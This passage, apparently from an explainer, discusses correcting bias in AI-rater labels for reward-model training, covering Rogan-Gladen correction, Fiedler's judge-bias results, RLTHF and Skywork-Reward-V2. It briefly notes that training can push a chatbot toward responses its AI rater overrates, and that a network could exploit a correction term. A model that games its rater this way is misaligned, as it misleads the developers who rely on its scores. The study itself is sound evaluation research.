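The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise here than one based on the expert labels alone. But it can be used for the next chatbot without new expert labels, provided the AI rater's $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same.

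*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen if they don't. Fiedler used AI raters to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's accuracy lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the AI rater.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected AI labels | −4.6 | −12.7 |
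| Rogan-Gladen, one audit for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Tuned correction, separate audits | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared audit showed a deficit of 33 points where there was a true lead of about 5, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero by a wide margin. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Separate audits correctly showed a lead but overestimated its size. When J is that low, the tuned correction relies almost entirely on the audited answers, so the AI labels can do little to correct for an unlucky sample.

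Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and being wary of any comparison where J is low or differs between the models. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the comparison is correct. In mathematics, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared audit still showed a clear lead for the wrong model.

The same problem can arise during the training of a single chatbot. As the chatbot changes, the results of an audit of the AI rater on last month's responses may no longer apply, especially if training has pushed the chatbot toward responses that the AI rater overrates.

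An audit can also calibrate a whole panel of AI raters, as *Calibrate, Don't Curate* recommends, but the paper's experiments are poor evidence that this works in practice. On one benchmark, rescaling the confidence of a majority vote raised its accuracy from 70.4% to 100%. Rescaling alone can't correct that many wrong verdicts, so the most likely explanation is that the right answer was always in the same position in the data and the method learned that position.

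### From a corrected average to a corrected reward model

Knowing that the AI labels favour A by 8 points doesn't show which labels are wrong, and a reward model learns from individual labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to logistic regression, which covers a Bradley-Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. The developer calculates the usual loss on the AI labels and adds the average difference between the loss on the expert labels and the loss on the AI labels in the audit. If $\Delta_j$ is A's lead in score on audited pair $j$, the added term simplifies to

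$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)\,\Delta_j$$

The term is zero for every pair the two raters agree on. On the 80 disputed pairs, it pushes the scores toward the expert's choice. If the AI rater chose the longer response in most of these pairs, the correction lowers the weight on length, which also changes the scores of all the other pairs.

This works because a few shared features connect the audited pairs to the rest. But a large neural network can learn to recognise individual pairs, and this formula keeps rewarding a larger lead, however large it already is. The network could therefore keep lowering the loss by giving the 80 disputed pairs ever more extreme scores, without learning anything about the others. Two projects that trained neural reward models instead used human labels to decide which AI labels to keep, replace or discard.

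### RLTHF: finding the labels that don't fit

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, propose "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", which looks for AI labels that conflict with the pattern in the others. It works as follows:

1. An AI rater, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by score gap, which is the reward model's score for the response that the AI rater chose minus its score for the other response. A large positive gap means that the label fits what the reward model learned. A small or negative gap means that it doesn't.
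4. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model strongly prefers the rejected response, the developer flips the labels without asking anyone. People label a batch of pairs just above that point.
5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with larger gaps. Doubtful AI labels stay out of the training data.
6. After several rounds of steps 3 to 5, the latest reward model relabels the whole dataset.

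The experiments used HH-RLHF, the pairs that Anthropic's crowdworkers labelled, and TL;DR, a set of paired summaries of Reddit posts. RLTHF ran on a random quarter of each dataset, and each round added human labels for 1% of the full dataset. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of TL;DR. Each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, as a human label for a randomly chosen pair.

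Choosing the right pairs for people to label wasn't enough on its own. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the developers counted each of the about 8,000 human labels only once and left the doubtful AI labels in the training data, accuracy reached just 75.8%, compared with 75.7% without any human labels.

### What RLTHF recovers

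The "human" labels in these experiments were an edited version of the original raters' choices, not expert judgments. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues thought many of the original labels were mistakes, so they trained a reward model on the full set and flipped every label that didn't match its prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth throughout, so RLTHF's accuracy measures how well it recovered them.

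The table shows how often chatbots trained on different labels beat the chatbot they started from, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

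The flipping seems to have helped, at least as judged by an AI rater. But it also made the target easier to reach, because a reward model can learn labels that agree with another reward model. It may have removed some of the best judgments, such as those of any crowdworkers who checked facts that the others ignored.

When RLTHF matches full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the effort, it is therefore reproducing a tidied version of crowdworkers' preferences. Reproducing doctors' judgment might take many more labels, because medical mistakes may depend on facts that differ from one pair to the next.

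Score gaps also can't reveal a mistake that the AI rater makes consistently. If the rater nearly always prefers the longer response, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the pairs the rater mislabeled because of length will have large positive gaps. If an expert corrected one of these labels, the correction would look like the error. RLTHF has people check some pairs near the top of the ranking, but they check fewer than 0.1% of the data, and only to catch a major mismatch.

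### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels as examples

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human-verified labels to guide AI raters as well as to check them. The company Skywork AI started with 40 million existing preference pairs, which came from more than 40 public sources, and worked in two stages. The first covered about a million pairs in eight rounds:

1. An AI model writes notes on each pair, including the type of task, how controversial the choice is, and a guideline for making it.
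2. Annotators label some of the pairs and correct the notes. AI raters label others.
3. The developers train a reward model on the AI labels and test it on the human-verified ones. They then look for unverified pairs that resemble those it found difficult. A pair it got wrong leads to eight similar ones, and a pair it got right with 90% confidence leads to one.
4. Several AI models label these new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples, and the developers combine their votes.

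The second stage needed no further human labels. The developers kept a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, AI raters judged the pair again, with human-verified examples for reference. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, helped filter the data. This left 26 million pairs.

The best reward model trained on the retained pairs averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6. Selection mattered more than the amount of data. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while about 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the previous best.

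### What the human labels contributed

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, but only in the first round, because repeating all eight rounds would have taken too long. Filtering pairs with AI raters alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and giving the AI raters similar human-verified examples added another 0.9.

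A further test varied what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators used | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels (initial reward model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Each group of annotators labeled a different set of pairs, and these sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the test began. The 0.4-point gain from annotators working without help is therefore too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the benefit came from annotators who had guidelines and tools and were required to look up factual claims and use an AI assistant to run any code.

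This is good evidence that careful verification helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human judgment. The annotators remained responsible for each decision, but AI assistance may have made their labels less independent of the AI raters' labels. A test in which AI raters used the same search engines and protocol would show how much the annotators added.

In this project, a "correct" label is whichever one an annotator chose under the protocol. The benchmarks are a more independent test than RLTHF's altered labels, because other researchers wrote them and some have objectively right answers. High scores don't rule out shared errors, though. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested AI raters and reward models for 12 kinds of bias and found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model was still highly susceptible to several.

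The method applies the annotators' preferences, as well as their knowledge, to the larger dataset. A reward model trained on their choices helps decide which of the 40 million pairs to keep, so the method may discard a pair because its original rater had different preferences. This can remove mistakes on factual questions, but on matters of taste it replaces many people's preferences with those of a small group.

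A random audit would show how well the finished labels match expert judgment. Suppose experts labelled 400 of the 26 million pairs without seeing the existing labels, and disagreed with 10% of those labels. The standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, the same as if the dataset had only 10,000 pairs. The audit would also need enough pairs from each important topic to estimate the disagreement rate for that topic separately.
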